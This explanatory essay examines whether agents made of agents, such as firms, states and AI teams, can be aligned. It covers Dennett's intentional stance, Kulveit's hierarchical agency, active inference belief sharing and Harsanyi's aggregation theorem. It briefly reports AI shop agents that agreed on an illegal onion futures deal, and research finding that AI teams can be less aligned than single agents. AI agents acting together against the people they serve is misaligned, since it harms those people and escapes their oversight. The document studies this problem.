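# Agents made of agents, and whether they can be aligned in a principled way

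## What is an agent made of other agents?

A composite agent is an agent whose parts are themselves agents. Cells make up animals, employees make up firms, citizens make up states, and lately teams of AI models have made up small businesses. Philosophers, economists and biologists have long studied such nested systems. AI researchers took them up later for a practical reason. They want to know whether someone who knows what each agent in a team pursues, and the rules the team works by, can tell what the team as a whole will pursue and whether that is what people want.

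Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a team of this kind, in which three AI agents ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets and approved or denied Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and stress balls. People stacked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals.

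One can predict this shop's behaviour tolerably well by treating it as a single business that wants profit. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, as expected of a business that had noticed it was losing money. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled over the same period, and both gave up the revenue entirely. This is odd for a single profit-seeker but makes more sense for two agents, one of which kept asking for leniency while the other refused more than a hundred requests and granted about eight times as many.

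The arrangement has since spread. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the shop, now has stores and cafés in which a lead agent directs sub-agents for procurement, logistics and customer messages. In the Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026), an investor describes a start-up with no employees that had a drug in animal testing.

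### When a collective counts as an agent

An agent is a system whose behaviour people can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, and a sub-agent is an agent that is part of a larger one. This definition of agency comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance uses what the thing is built to do, which is how most people predict their computers. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. In Dennett's recipe for this stance, quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, one works out what the thing ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on both. For Dennett, anything this recipe predicts well is a believer in the full sense, with no further requirement about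 what goes on inside it.

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, applies the recipe to collectives. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a text in the form of a conversation with the AI model Claude, he concedes that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real "superagent" from agents that happen to be in the same place. So he asks whether it helps to model the collective as an agent. An ant colony probably passes this test, because "it wants to grow and protect its queen" predicts more than tracking every ant, while a crowd in a shopping mall probably fails. He is interested in systems where at least two layers pass at once.

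Dennett's test is permissive, and people disagree about whether that is a fault. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional, allows many readings of one system as an agent, and doubts that anyone can sort agents from non-agents even in principle. *A phylogeny of agents* applies this to a fully automated AI firm, which an observer can describe as a market, as a prediction system or as a maximiser of some quantity. The same firm may then be aligned under one description and misaligned under another. Christian List and Philip Pettit instead hold that a well-organised firm or court is in fact an agent, because social science could not otherwise make sense of what it does. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises their view that a group agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it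 would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. In practice the two camps will agree about most firms, though Dennett's version has the advantage that one can try to measure it.

### Four tools, and the test in numbers

A *probability distribution* gives every possible outcome a number from 0 to 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. For example, the next tungsten cube a shop orders might sell with probability 0.7 and stay unsold with probability 0.3. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, say 30 for a sale and −50 for an unsold cube. *Expected utility* is the average of these utilities, weighted by probability, which here is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 6. If ordering nothing is worth 0, an agent that maximises expected utility orders the cube.

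An *equilibrium* is a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two sales agents in one shop can each hold the price or give a discount. If both hold, each earns 5. If one discounts alone, it earns 7 and the other earns 1. If both discount, each earns 3. An agent earns 2 more by discounting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is that both discount, and the shop earns 6 instead of 10. A single agent that wanted money would hold both prices, so modelling the shop as one would predict the wrong prices.

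Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a formal test for this sort of mismatch. They write two causal models of the same system, a detailed one in which every member decides for itself and a coarse one in which the group is a single decision-maker that maximises its expected utility, given what everyone else does. They then make a change in the detailed model, translate it into the coarse one, and compare the results. If the two models give the same distribution of outcomes for every change that has a translation, the coarse model is a valid abstraction and the group counts as a collective agent.

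Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is the actor-critic design, a common way to build systems that learn from reward. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and is scored only on accuracy. The actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Neither part has reward as its goal, but they prove that, in a version with a single decision, the pair behaves as one agent whose utility function is the reward. A whole can therefore have a goal that none of its parts has, so it can be a mistake to infer a team's goals from those of its members.

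Conversely, the parts can have intentions that the whole lacks, as a toy model in the comments under Kulveit's text shows. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. A player who expects the opponent to anticipate any fixed choice does best to flip, so each flip makes sense on its own. But if the pair is treated as one decision-maker, no goal makes double flipping its single best choice. Two flips give each of the four results a quarter of the time, and the average of four utilities can't exceed the highest of them.

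For matters of degree, Jørgensen and colleagues simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country may pollute. Citizen $i$ of country $c$ has the utility function

$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}q_c - b_{ci}q_c^2 - d_{ci}Q_W^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the country's own pollution and $Q_W$ the world total. Each country gets a utility function of the same shape with its own three coefficients. The simulation then shifts the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and checks how well the five-agent model predicts the new pollution levels. The baseline is a forecast that nothing changes.

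| Voting rule | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the cost their vote imposes on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator (a lottery picks one citizen to decide) | 5.077 | 4.645 |

In these figures, whether a country looks like an agent depends on the rule that combines its citizens. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. A neural network learns how to translate citizens' preferences into a country's coefficients, and once the effect of world pollution is fixed, the rest can be set to fit any pollution level. Low error therefore mainly shows that the outcome is predictable from the preferences, and a lottery's outcome is unpredictable by design. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they prioritized simplicity over realism.

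Everything maximises a constant utility function, so even a stone would count as an agent. The paper therefore reserves "non-trivial" agency for things that behave differently when their circumstances change. It proves that if none of the parts responds to its surroundings, the whole they make up cannot be a non-trivial agent, provided the coarse model keeps all the information on which the whole acts.

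### What Kulveit wants from a theory

Kulveit's complaint is that nobody has a good general mathematics for such systems. Kulveit sets three requirements for one:

1. Objects at every level are of the same type. If agents vote and the result is a contract, the theory fails, because a contract is a different sort of thing from an agent.
2. The theory can express real situations. Kulveit mentions conflicts between layers, layers with different beliefs, a corporation that wants its employees to be more loyal, and a superagent that gains agency at its sub-agents' expense.
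3. The objects have intentions, so that something in the mathematics stands for beliefs and goals.

A theory that meets the same-type requirement is *scale-free*. Richard Ngo, who has his own proposal called coalitional agency, points out in the comments that a theory whose three layers do three different jobs is hierarchical but not scale-free.

The existing candidates each miss something. Game theory has preferences and strategies, but players, coalitions and games are usually different types of object. In mechanism design, the economics of rule-making, agents and mechanisms are also different types. Cartesian Frames, a formalism by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, suits actions better than beliefs or goals. Kulveit is more hopeful about active inference, a theory from neuroscience that expresses nearly everything as beliefs.

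Kulveit hopes nested agency will get a mathematical theory, as conflict and cooperation did with game theory. Before John von Neumann, Thomas Schelling and others developed game theory, knowledge of conflict and cooperation was scattered through books on military strategy, gambling, board games and ethics. Kulveit suspects that most people at the time thought mathematics was for physics and couldn't help with something as fuzzy as betrayal. Someone who read across those fields might have noticed the same gaps in each. He thinks nested agency is at that stage now, with informal understanding scattered across the study of firms, states and organisms. He would like the eventual theory to explain what it means for a superagent to be kind to its sub-agents.

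The analogy to game theory is weak evidence that this lore has a common mathematics underneath, since it shows only that scattered lore sometimes does. Another commenter under Kulveit's text warns against using one framework for all levels, because in physics the rules for small parts and for large wholes can differ completely. Few people are working on this question. *Aligning what?*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that five to ten people work full-time on alignment above and below the level of the single AI system.

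### Do minds have sub-agents?

The idea that wholes and parts might be the same kind of thing is much older than AI teams. Arthur Koestler coined the word *holon* in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967) for anything that is both a whole made of parts and a part of a larger whole. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small, mindless agents.

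The sharpest objection to Kulveit is to Minsky's picture of the mind as many agents. One commenter on Kulveit's text argues that a single human mind is very poorly modelled this way, and that the idea has always been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter grants that such a model is possible but finds it of little use, and expects the first AI systems with general intelligence to have components that likewise aren't much like agents.

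A separate comment suggests that a theory may need a spectrum of "agentness" instead of a yes or no, since humans are fairly agent-like and mobs, corporations and countries somewhat less so. *Notes on Compositional Agency* attributes a similar view to the biologist Michael Levin, who sees no strict line between agency and its absence. If one could score agency with a number, a system's parts would score only slightly less than the system itself. The notes also report, second-hand, a stricter criterion from Ngo, under which a part is a sub-agent only if it is aware of its situation and responds to it strategically.

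Treating agency as a matter of degree doesn't really answer the objection that describing minds in terms of sub-agents isn't useful, because a part with little agency may be exactly the kind of part for which the description is useless. By Dennett's own standard, someone would have to show that modeling a person as several agents predicts that person better than modeling them as one. The spectrum does keep this dispute about minds from extending to teams like the lunchroom shop. Each member of that team is a language model with its own role, tools and correspondence, so it easily passes the test for agency, whatever is true of the inside of a brain or a single model.

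### Three claims, and two kinds of alignment

Work on composite agents tends to run three claims together:

- One theory fits every level.
- Every part gains from belonging to the whole.
- Aligned parts make an aligned whole.

None of these claims implies another. A scale-free theory could describe a tyranny and its subjects in the same terms even though the subjects are worse off for belonging to it, and Kulveit wants a theory that can express such cases. Every firm in a price-fixing cartel gains from belonging, but customers pay higher prices. The claim about aligned parts is that alignment is *composable*, meaning that the whole is sure to be aligned if its parts are aligned and joined by stated rules. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude from experiments with AI teams that alignment is not composable by default (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual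 agents*).

Alignment is agreement between what a system pursues and what some party wants, so the word "aligned" is also ambiguous unless that party is named. Agents in a team can be aligned with each other or with the people they are supposed to serve. In the lunchroom shop, Claudius and Cash once agreed with each other on a plan that would have served those people badly. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem and Cash was delighted, but a US law of 1958, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts, and the deal was dropped only when another member of staff mentioned it. Anthropic notes that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. In contrast, when Cash refused Claudius's requests, the conflict within the team benefited the shop.

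A collective may acquire a goal that none of its members chose. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that people in collectives of more than about a thousand communicate too little to share complex values, so they coordinate on the one goal they can all guess the others share, which is the collective's survival. Its examples (AI safety labs that turned to building more capable AI, communist states that turned nationalist) fit the conjecture, but they are hand-picked.

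## Can nested agents share goals by sharing a model of the world?

Active inference is the candidate that gives Kulveit most hope. In this theory, perception and action both serve to make an agent's observations fit its generative model, its probabilistic model of what causes those observations. The neuroscientist Karl Friston is the theory's best-known advocate. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2024), Friston, Ramstead and colleagues propose building AI on it. They imagine a network of people and machines in which small intelligences make up larger ones, and they expect the members to share goals because they share a model of the world. If that works, a designer could align a team's goals just by getting the agents to understand their situation in the same way, rather than aligning them one at a time.

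### From a boundary to a goal

The argument starts from the physical claim that a thing is separate from its surroundings only if some parts of the universe have no direct effect on others. Air temperature, for example, affects a person's skin directly but affects the liver only through the skin. The skin is part of a *Markov blanket*, a set of states that makes the inside and the outside statistically independent once those states are known. Someone who already knows the state of the skin learns nothing more about the liver from the air temperature. Sensory states in the blanket carry influence inwards, and active states carry it outwards.

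Such a boundary doesn't last by itself in a changing world. Friston and colleagues argue that it can persist only to the extent that the system predicts and controls what happens there, which requires at least an implicit model of how the outside world causes what arrives. They call this upkeep *self-evidencing*, meaning that a system continues to exist by gathering evidence for a model of its own characteristic way of life. "Evidence" here is a technical term for the probability that the model gave to the actual observations.

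This probability is usually too hard to compute, so the theory uses a stand-in, *variational free energy*. For an observation $o$, hidden states of the world $s$, prior beliefs $P(s)$ and new beliefs $Q(s)$, it is

$$F = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)]}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ln P(o \mid s)]}_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

Complexity measures how far the new beliefs have moved from the old ones, and accuracy measures how well the new beliefs account for the observation. An agent that minimises $F$ changes its beliefs only as much as the observation warrants.

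For example, suppose someone in a dark room thinks it equally likely that there is or isn't an elephant in it, and then touches something that feels like a trunk. The probability of feeling this is 0.75 if there is an elephant and 0.25 if there isn't.

| New belief in the elephant | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.84 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.69 |
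| 99% | 0.64 | −0.30 | 0.94 |

Free energy is lowest at 75%, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. Staying at 50% explains the trunk badly. Moving to 99% explains it better, but the added complexity outweighs the improvement.

So far the theory contains only beliefs, and it treats goals as a special kind of belief. The agent's model includes a distribution over the observations it expects to have, given the kind of thing it is. A person expects very firmly not to be eaten, and expects coffee in the morning less firmly, so they will accept tea instead. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that modellers usually hold this part of the model fixed. The agent can't stop expecting coffee, so it can only fulfil the expectation by getting some.

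To choose between plans, the agent estimates the *expected free energy* of each plan $\pi$ and favours low values:

$$G(\pi) = -\,(\text{expected information gain}) - \mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}[\ln P(o \mid C)].$$

Here $C$ stands for the agent's preferences, so the last term is low when the plan probably leads to outcomes the agent prefers. The information term makes the agent curious, so it will switch on the light in a dark room even if it places no value on light itself. Friston and colleagues treat a form of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to maximise reward, as the special case where the agent has one precise preference, for an outcome called reward, and hardly any others.

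None of these steps requires a brain, so Friston and colleagues also apply them to things made of other things, "from rocks to rockstars". A team with a Markov blanket has a generative model too, with its own beliefs and preferences. In theory, this meets two of Kulveit's requirements, because the objects at every level are of the same type and the mathematics can represent beliefs and goals. It is harder to meet his other requirement, that the theory can express real situations such as a conflict between layers. Ngo complains that active inference has no good way to represent conflict inside an agent.

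### Six friends and an elephant

The white paper gives the example of someone alone in a dark room who gropes about, finds what seem to be a tail, several legs and eventually a trunk, and concludes that there is an elephant. If five friends are in the room too and everyone calls out what they feel, the group reaches this conclusion much faster. The group updates its beliefs in much the same way as the person alone, but in parallel.

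Friston and colleagues say the group is "not quite" one brain with twelve hands. The friends can use one another's reports only because they already have the same notions of a trunk, a leg and a tail, and words for them. Each friend must also distinguish where they are feeling, which is particular to them, from what is in the room, which is the same for everyone. So the friends need to share a generative model, or at least parts of one.

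The paper argues that an agent that maximises evidence tries to make its world predictable. Much of that world consists of other agents, which are trying to predict the agent in turn. If they all work from the same model, each can predict the rest, so agents that interact should come to share at least parts of their models. Shared goals then arise from these shared generative models, which the paper calls "shared narratives".

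The messages between such agents would be probability distributions, or the numbers that summarise them, so every statement would include a degree of confidence. Each message would also specify which part of the shared model it concerns and where it came from. An agent would attend to the messages it expects to learn most from.

How much a group gains from pooling its clues depends on where the clues came from. Suppose one friend feels a trunk and another feels a leg, and each clue is three times as likely with an elephant in the room as without one. Starting from even odds, the first clue takes the group to 3 to 1 and the second to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the second friend only repeats what the first one said, the correct odds are still 3 to 1, or 75%. A group that triples the odds for each repetition anyway will be too confident, reaching 27 to 1 after one more. Claudius and Cash were close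 to this position with the onion contract. Both ran on the same model, so Cash's delight added little evidence to Claudius's opinion.

### The VERSES roadmap

All twenty people who signed the white paper list the research lab of VERSES, a Los Angeles company, as an affiliation. The paper presents both a theory and a development plan. It classes deep learning as stage S0, or "systemic" intelligence, followed by four more stages.

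| Stage | What the system can do | Proof of principle | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, sentient | Form beliefs, and act to learn and to get what it prefers | Established | 6 months |
| S2, sophisticated | Plan by asking what it will come to know or believe | Established | 1 year |
| S3, sympathetic | Recognise the dispositions of users and other AI systems, and take their perspective | Provisional | 2 years |
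| S4, shared | Form a collective intelligence with people and other S3 systems | Aspirational | 8 years |

Friston and colleagues stress that "sentient" here means only responsive to the senses, not conscious. They match S2 to what people usually call artificial general intelligence, and S4 roughly to superintelligence.

These dates look very optimistic. The paper's current version is dated January 2024, which would put S2 in January 2025 and S3 a year later. The planned first practical step was a common language and message protocol with spatial addresses, which an IEEE working group was developing as an open standard. The work on belief sharing that VERSES researchers published in 2024 is on a far smaller scale than the roadmap. It uses simulations of two to four agents to test the part of the theory about shared facts.

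### Lookouts, echo chambers and robots

In *Federated inference and belief sharing* (2024), Friston, Parr and colleagues simulate three lookouts who sit back to back while a visitor walks around them. Each lookout sees about a third of the horizon and can tell friend from foe only at close range. All three constantly broadcast their beliefs about where the visitor is, how near it is and whether it is friendly. By the third step of an eight-step run, the third lookout has worked out the visitor's location without having seen it. Without communication, the same lookout becomes sure only at the fifth step, when the visitor comes into its view. At one point, though, the first lookout did slightly worse with communication than without it.

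The lookouts can also learn their language. A newcomer that doesn't know what the calls mean learns nearly all of the language in 32 episodes by seeing and hearing the same things as its "parent". When Friston and colleagues replaced the parents with such children one after another, the language survived almost unchanged. Three lookouts that began with random associations between calls and locations shared nearly the same vocabulary after about 128 episodes, although they ended up with one word for two neighbouring locations. In a further test, a lookout that had to learn to interpret what it saw was as good as the others after about 64 episodes if it could hear them talk, but was still struggling after 512 if it couldn't.

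These results are good, but they concern knowledge rather than goals. A lookout can choose only where to look, and it chooses purely to gain information. No agent in the simulation wants the visitor to come closer while another wants it to leave.

Even as a way to share knowledge, the scheme is flawed, because a lookout adds the others' whole beliefs to its own, including what they believed before they looked. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't ordinary Bayesian updating, and they compare the resulting consensus to a "hive mind". A lookout can't hear its own voice, so it doesn't count its own belief twice. But if two lookouts start from the same rumour, each hears it from the other and counts it again.

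In *Belief sharing* (2024), Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues at VERSES show that sharing beliefs can go badly wrong. Their agents search for an object on a small network of locations. In one run, two agents start with a slight belief that the object is at location 11 or 13 and can't gather any more evidence about where it is. They grow steadily more confident anyway, because each hears its own belief back from the other. In another run, four agents start out convinced that the object is at location 1. All of them eventually go there and observe that it isn't, but none can drop the belief, because the others' messages outweigh what each agent sees for itself.

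Çatal and colleagues propose that agents send only new evidence, not their prior beliefs. This removed both the echo chamber and the self-doubt in the runs designed to show them. Across all starting positions, however, agents that sent only new evidence found the object about as often as agents that shared whole beliefs. Both did better than agents that didn't communicate, so double counting may do little harm when the shared starting belief is mild or roughly right.

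Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, can say more exactly when it does harm. If $n$ robots begin a round with a common belief $q_{\text{common}}$ and end it with beliefs $q_1$ to $q_n$, the correct combined belief is

$$q_{\text{team}} \propto \frac{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}{q_{\text{common}}^{\,n-1}}.$$

The division removes the extra copies of what everyone believed at the start. If two agents both put the odds that a rumour is true at 3 to 1, and neither has seen any evidence, their combined odds stay at 3 to 1, whereas multiplication alone would give 9 to 1.

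Wu and colleagues tested this with simulated rovers that gain 10 points for sampling a good rock and lose 10 for a bad one. Half the rocks are good. When the rovers started out believing this, the correction made no difference to their score. When they started out giving each rock only about an 18% chance of being good, the correction raised their score from 26.5 to 30.9 and the accuracy of their beliefs from 0.72 to 0.95. Without the correction, three robots that multiply their beliefs would turn 18% into about 1% in one round, before any of them has looked at a rock.

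The formula assumes that the robots' observations are independent given the true state of the world. If two sensors share a fault, the team would have to track where each piece of evidence came from. Sending only new evidence doesn't solve this, because two agents with the same blind spot will both send the same mistake as new evidence. This limits what the method could do for teams of AI agents that run on the same model.

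### Does a boundary make an agent?

The white paper's case for groups rests on the claim that anything that maintains a boundary has a model, and that anything with a model performs inference. Friston and colleagues accept that everything that exists can therefore be described this way. They write in a footnote that rocks aren't agents as such, but that the inside of a rock "knows" that its surroundings are well below the melting point of rock.

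If the argument covers rocks as well as people, a boundary can't be what makes something an agent. Agency must require something more, such as planning, which the roadmap introduces only at S1. Showing that a group, such as a firm, has a Markov blanket therefore doesn't show that it is an agent.

Under the same mathematics, collectives qualify as agents just as easily. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) recounts a proof by Conor Heins and others about the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets. If one treats every spin in the network as an active inference agent, the network as a whole performs inference under a model of its own. This is a real mathematical link between two levels, which few theories in this area have. However, Waade and colleagues point out that it holds in a rather specific setting and that the network has no direct relation to an environment.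 By Dennett's standard, the magnet would also count as an agent only if treating it as one helped people predict it better, and existing physics already predicts it well.

A blanket in the mathematics also need not match a boundary in the world. Waade and colleagues note that the separation is statistical and "not necessarily also causal". Once the blanket's variables are known, the variables inside it carry no extra information about those outside, but this does not show that anything in the world keeps the two apart.

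The defenders' best reply is that none of this matters much in practice. As Waade and colleagues say, one can use active inference to model behaviour without accepting Friston's claims about everything that has a boundary. Researchers can then test, case by case, whether a group-level model describes the group well. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* does this for schools of fish, which can follow a gradient of light and dark even though a single fish senses only the brightness where it is. It constructs a model whose beliefs about the gradient would belong to the whole school, and hypothesizes that the fish carry out the inference through how they move together.

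Waade and colleagues built groups of 4, 8, 16 or 100 members and tried to recover each group's model from the outside. Each group chose among three slot machines, one of which gave the preferred outcome 80% of the time and the others 20%. One agent passed each outcome on to all the members, every member voted for a machine, and another agent picked a machine with a probability equal to its share of the vote. The researchers built this structure in by hand, so the experiment doesn't test whether groups form blankets by themselves. They treated each group as one player and estimated its *action precision*, which is high if the player reliably picks what it thinks best and low if it picks almost at random.

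When the members were identical, the group had the same precision as each member. When the members differed in precision, the group's precision rose with their average, but more slowly. The voting rule mattered a lot, as it did for the simulated countries of Jørgensen and colleagues. With a plain majority vote, the group became far more decisive than its members, and this effect grew with the number of members.

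### Shared facts and separate wants

Waade and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to the question of shared goals. Every member had the same accurate beliefs about the three machines. Only their preferences varied, and some members now wanted the outcome that others wanted to avoid. The group's precision fell sharply because the votes contradicted one another.

Sharing facts did not bring the members' preferences closer together. An outside observer could also easily mistake such a group for a single agent with weak preferences, even though its members had definite ones. Waade and colleagues point out that a player with no preference behaves just like a player with very low precision. Precision was the only adjustable number in their group-level model, so disagreement within the group could show up only as noise.

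Active inference represents facts and preferences separately. Its standard model has components for how states of the world cause observations (A), how those states change (B), preferences (C) and beliefs about the starting state (D). Two agents can therefore agree on A, B and D but have different preferences.

Two agents in a shop can agree on every fact and still choose different actions. For example, both might think that a discount will produce a pleased customer with probability 0.9 and a full profit margin with probability 0.1, and that holding the price will produce them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The first agent's preferences put 0.8 on pleased customers and 0.2 on full margins, and the second agent's preferences are the reverse. Neither has anything left to learn, so only the preference term of $G$ counts. For the first agent, this term is 0.36 for the discount and 1.33 for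 holding the price. For the second, it is 1.47 and 0.50. Lower is better, so the first agent gives the discount and the second refuses. Exchanging beliefs would not change these values, because the agents already believe the same things.

When active inference researchers say that shared goals come from shared models, "the same model" often includes the preferences. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* describes work in which components that each follow active inference produce a pattern together, the way cells produce a body, provided they all have the same model with the same parameters, including C, which represents preferences. What is best for each member is then also best for the group. But in that case the modeller has put the shared goal in at the start, so the result can't explain where shared goals come from.

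Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, make the bolder claim that alignment between the agents' optima "emerges endogenously" from their interaction. In a flocking simulation from *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2023), as summarised by Waade and colleagues, particles come to move together although each has only simple expectations about such things as its distance from its neighbours. Group order can therefore arise without any member having a group goal, but it doesn't follow that members with different goals will come to share one. In discussing the lookouts, Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the point where each individual settles may not be one where the group does well, and they call it an open question how members should change their models for the group's sake.

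A defender could say that preferences are expectations in this framework, and that expectations change around other people. Friston and colleagues observe that people want to be like their friends and neighbours as well as to be liked by them. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* describes how members of a group align their expectations through dialogue. This is quite plausible for customs. Someone who moves to a town where everybody shakes hands will soon expect to shake hands, and will perhaps feel uneasy without it. It is less plausible when people want something only one of them can have. The agents in the lookout simulations also converged on the meaning of calls, not on preferences, and the formal models usually keep preferences (C) fixed.

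An agent can understand others without wishing them well. A fox that has an excellent model of a rabbit is better at catching it. Stage S3 of the roadmap is about agents that can take another's perspective, and Friston and colleagues discuss the alignment of AI with people largely in these terms. The white paper lists predator-prey systems and a loss of healthy diversity among the outcomes to avoid, but its theory offers no clear reason why shared models should make either less likely. The demand for diversity is also in tension with the demand for one model. Friston and colleagues want a network of unique individuals with different experiences. Such individuals could easily share concepts, but would be less likely to have identical preferences.

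A designer might respond by copying one set of preferences into every agent. Since a preference here is a probability distribution, the designer could also try to merge the members' different preferences into one distribution, as pooling theory does. Either way, the agents could still conflict, because in active inference an agent's preferences concern its own observations. If two agents have the same preferences and each expects to be the one who eats the apple, they will fight over it. To avoid this, the preferences would have to be about what happens to the team, regardless of which agent observes it.

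Even then the agents can get in each other's way, and a shared model can make this worse because agents with the same beliefs find the same things worth investigating. When Wu and colleagues put two robots on a small grid where the first to arrive gets the apple, the robots headed for the same spot in 82% of rounds. This fell to 34% when the robots committed to their plans in turn, each taking account of the plans already announced. When the rovers started with a correct belief, better sharing of beliefs had made no difference, but announcing plans in turn raised their score from 31.4 to 34.2.

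A shared model can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues had three robots map the temperatures in a real building using a model that didn't fit the data well. With both the corrected beliefs and the announced plans, the average error was 0.354. A cruder method, which assigned each robot the area nearest to it and kept it there, had an average error of 0.292.

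## Can the parts' goals be added up into one goal?

Two agents that agree on every fact can still want different things. A designer who wants a team to have one goal must make it from the members' separate goals, and the simplest way is to add them up. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under assumptions many people find hard to reject, adding is the only way. His theorem meets Kulveit's same-type requirement, since the group is itself an agent with a utility function. It would also make teams much easier to predict, because anyone who knew each member's utility function and how much it counted would know what the team would pursue.

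### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with probabilities on which everyone agrees. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

1. Every member chooses between lotteries by expected utility.
2. The group does so too.
3. Whenever all members are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

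$$U_G = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n + c.$$

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each gets utility 1 from a banana and 0 from a coconut. The group's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Now compare two lotteries that depend on a coin toss:

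- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. Tails, both get coconuts.
- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. Tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Both people are therefore indifferent between the lotteries, so the group must be too. Since two coconuts are worth 0 to the group, the apple and the strawberry together must be worth as much to it as the apple alone plus the strawberry alone. The group's utility therefore has to be a sum, with no bonus for both people being happy at once and no penalty for leaving one of them out.

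The rest of the proof shows how much each fruit adds to the group's utility. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann has anything at stake, so the group should rank the options as she does. Her apple then adds her utility for it, multiplied by a fixed weight. Suppose her apple is worth 0.5 to her, Bob's strawberry is worth 0.75 to him, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The group's utility is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the group would be as happy with the apple and strawberry as with a 60% chance of two bananas and a 40% chance of two coconuts.

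This last step needs slightly more than Harsanyi's third assumption. That assumption allows negative weights, because a group that wanted Ann to do well and Bob to do badly would still be indifferent whenever Ann and Bob both were. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the assumption that a group must prefer a lottery that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, which makes every weight positive.

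The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are. If Claudius wants happy customers and Cash wants profit margins, their shop could give away almost everything, almost nothing, or any amount in between and still satisfy every assumption. The size of a weight also doesn't mean much by itself, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten leaves her preferences the same but gives her ten times the influence, unless her weight is divided by ten. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) imagines a Cookie Monster who gets a "bazillion" utility from every cookie, so a group that adds utilities would devote nearly all its resources to him.

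For similar reasons, the economist Amartya Sen held that Harsanyi had only found a way to represent a group's preferences, which had little ethical significance. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply to him by starting from a separate utilitarian ranking that adds up individual utilities where there is no risk. They show that anyone who obeys Harsanyi's conditions must evaluate outcomes by a weighted version of that sum. This gives the numbers a moral meaning but doesn't determine the weights. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend the theorem to members and groups that can't rank every pair of options. Describing such a group takes a set of weighted sums, which may have different weights.

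### Ngo's cake

Ngo thinks a weighted sum is a bad deal for the members. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they want to merge into one agent that will divide a cake between them. If Alice gets a share $x$ and has weight $w$, the merged agent maximises

$$wx + (1-w)(1-x) = (1-w) + (2w-1)x.$$

If $w$ is above one half, this is highest when Alice gets the whole cake, and if $w$ is below one half, it is highest when Bob does. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets what, and the smallest bribe could make it give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin for the cake, but an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its results. The loser of the toss would also have a strong reason to back out.

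The result depends on the utilities being linear. Suppose instead that half a cake is worth 20 to each person and a whole cake is worth 30, because the first slices matter most. With equal weights, the merged agent gets 40 from splitting the cake and 30 from giving it all to one person, so it splits it.

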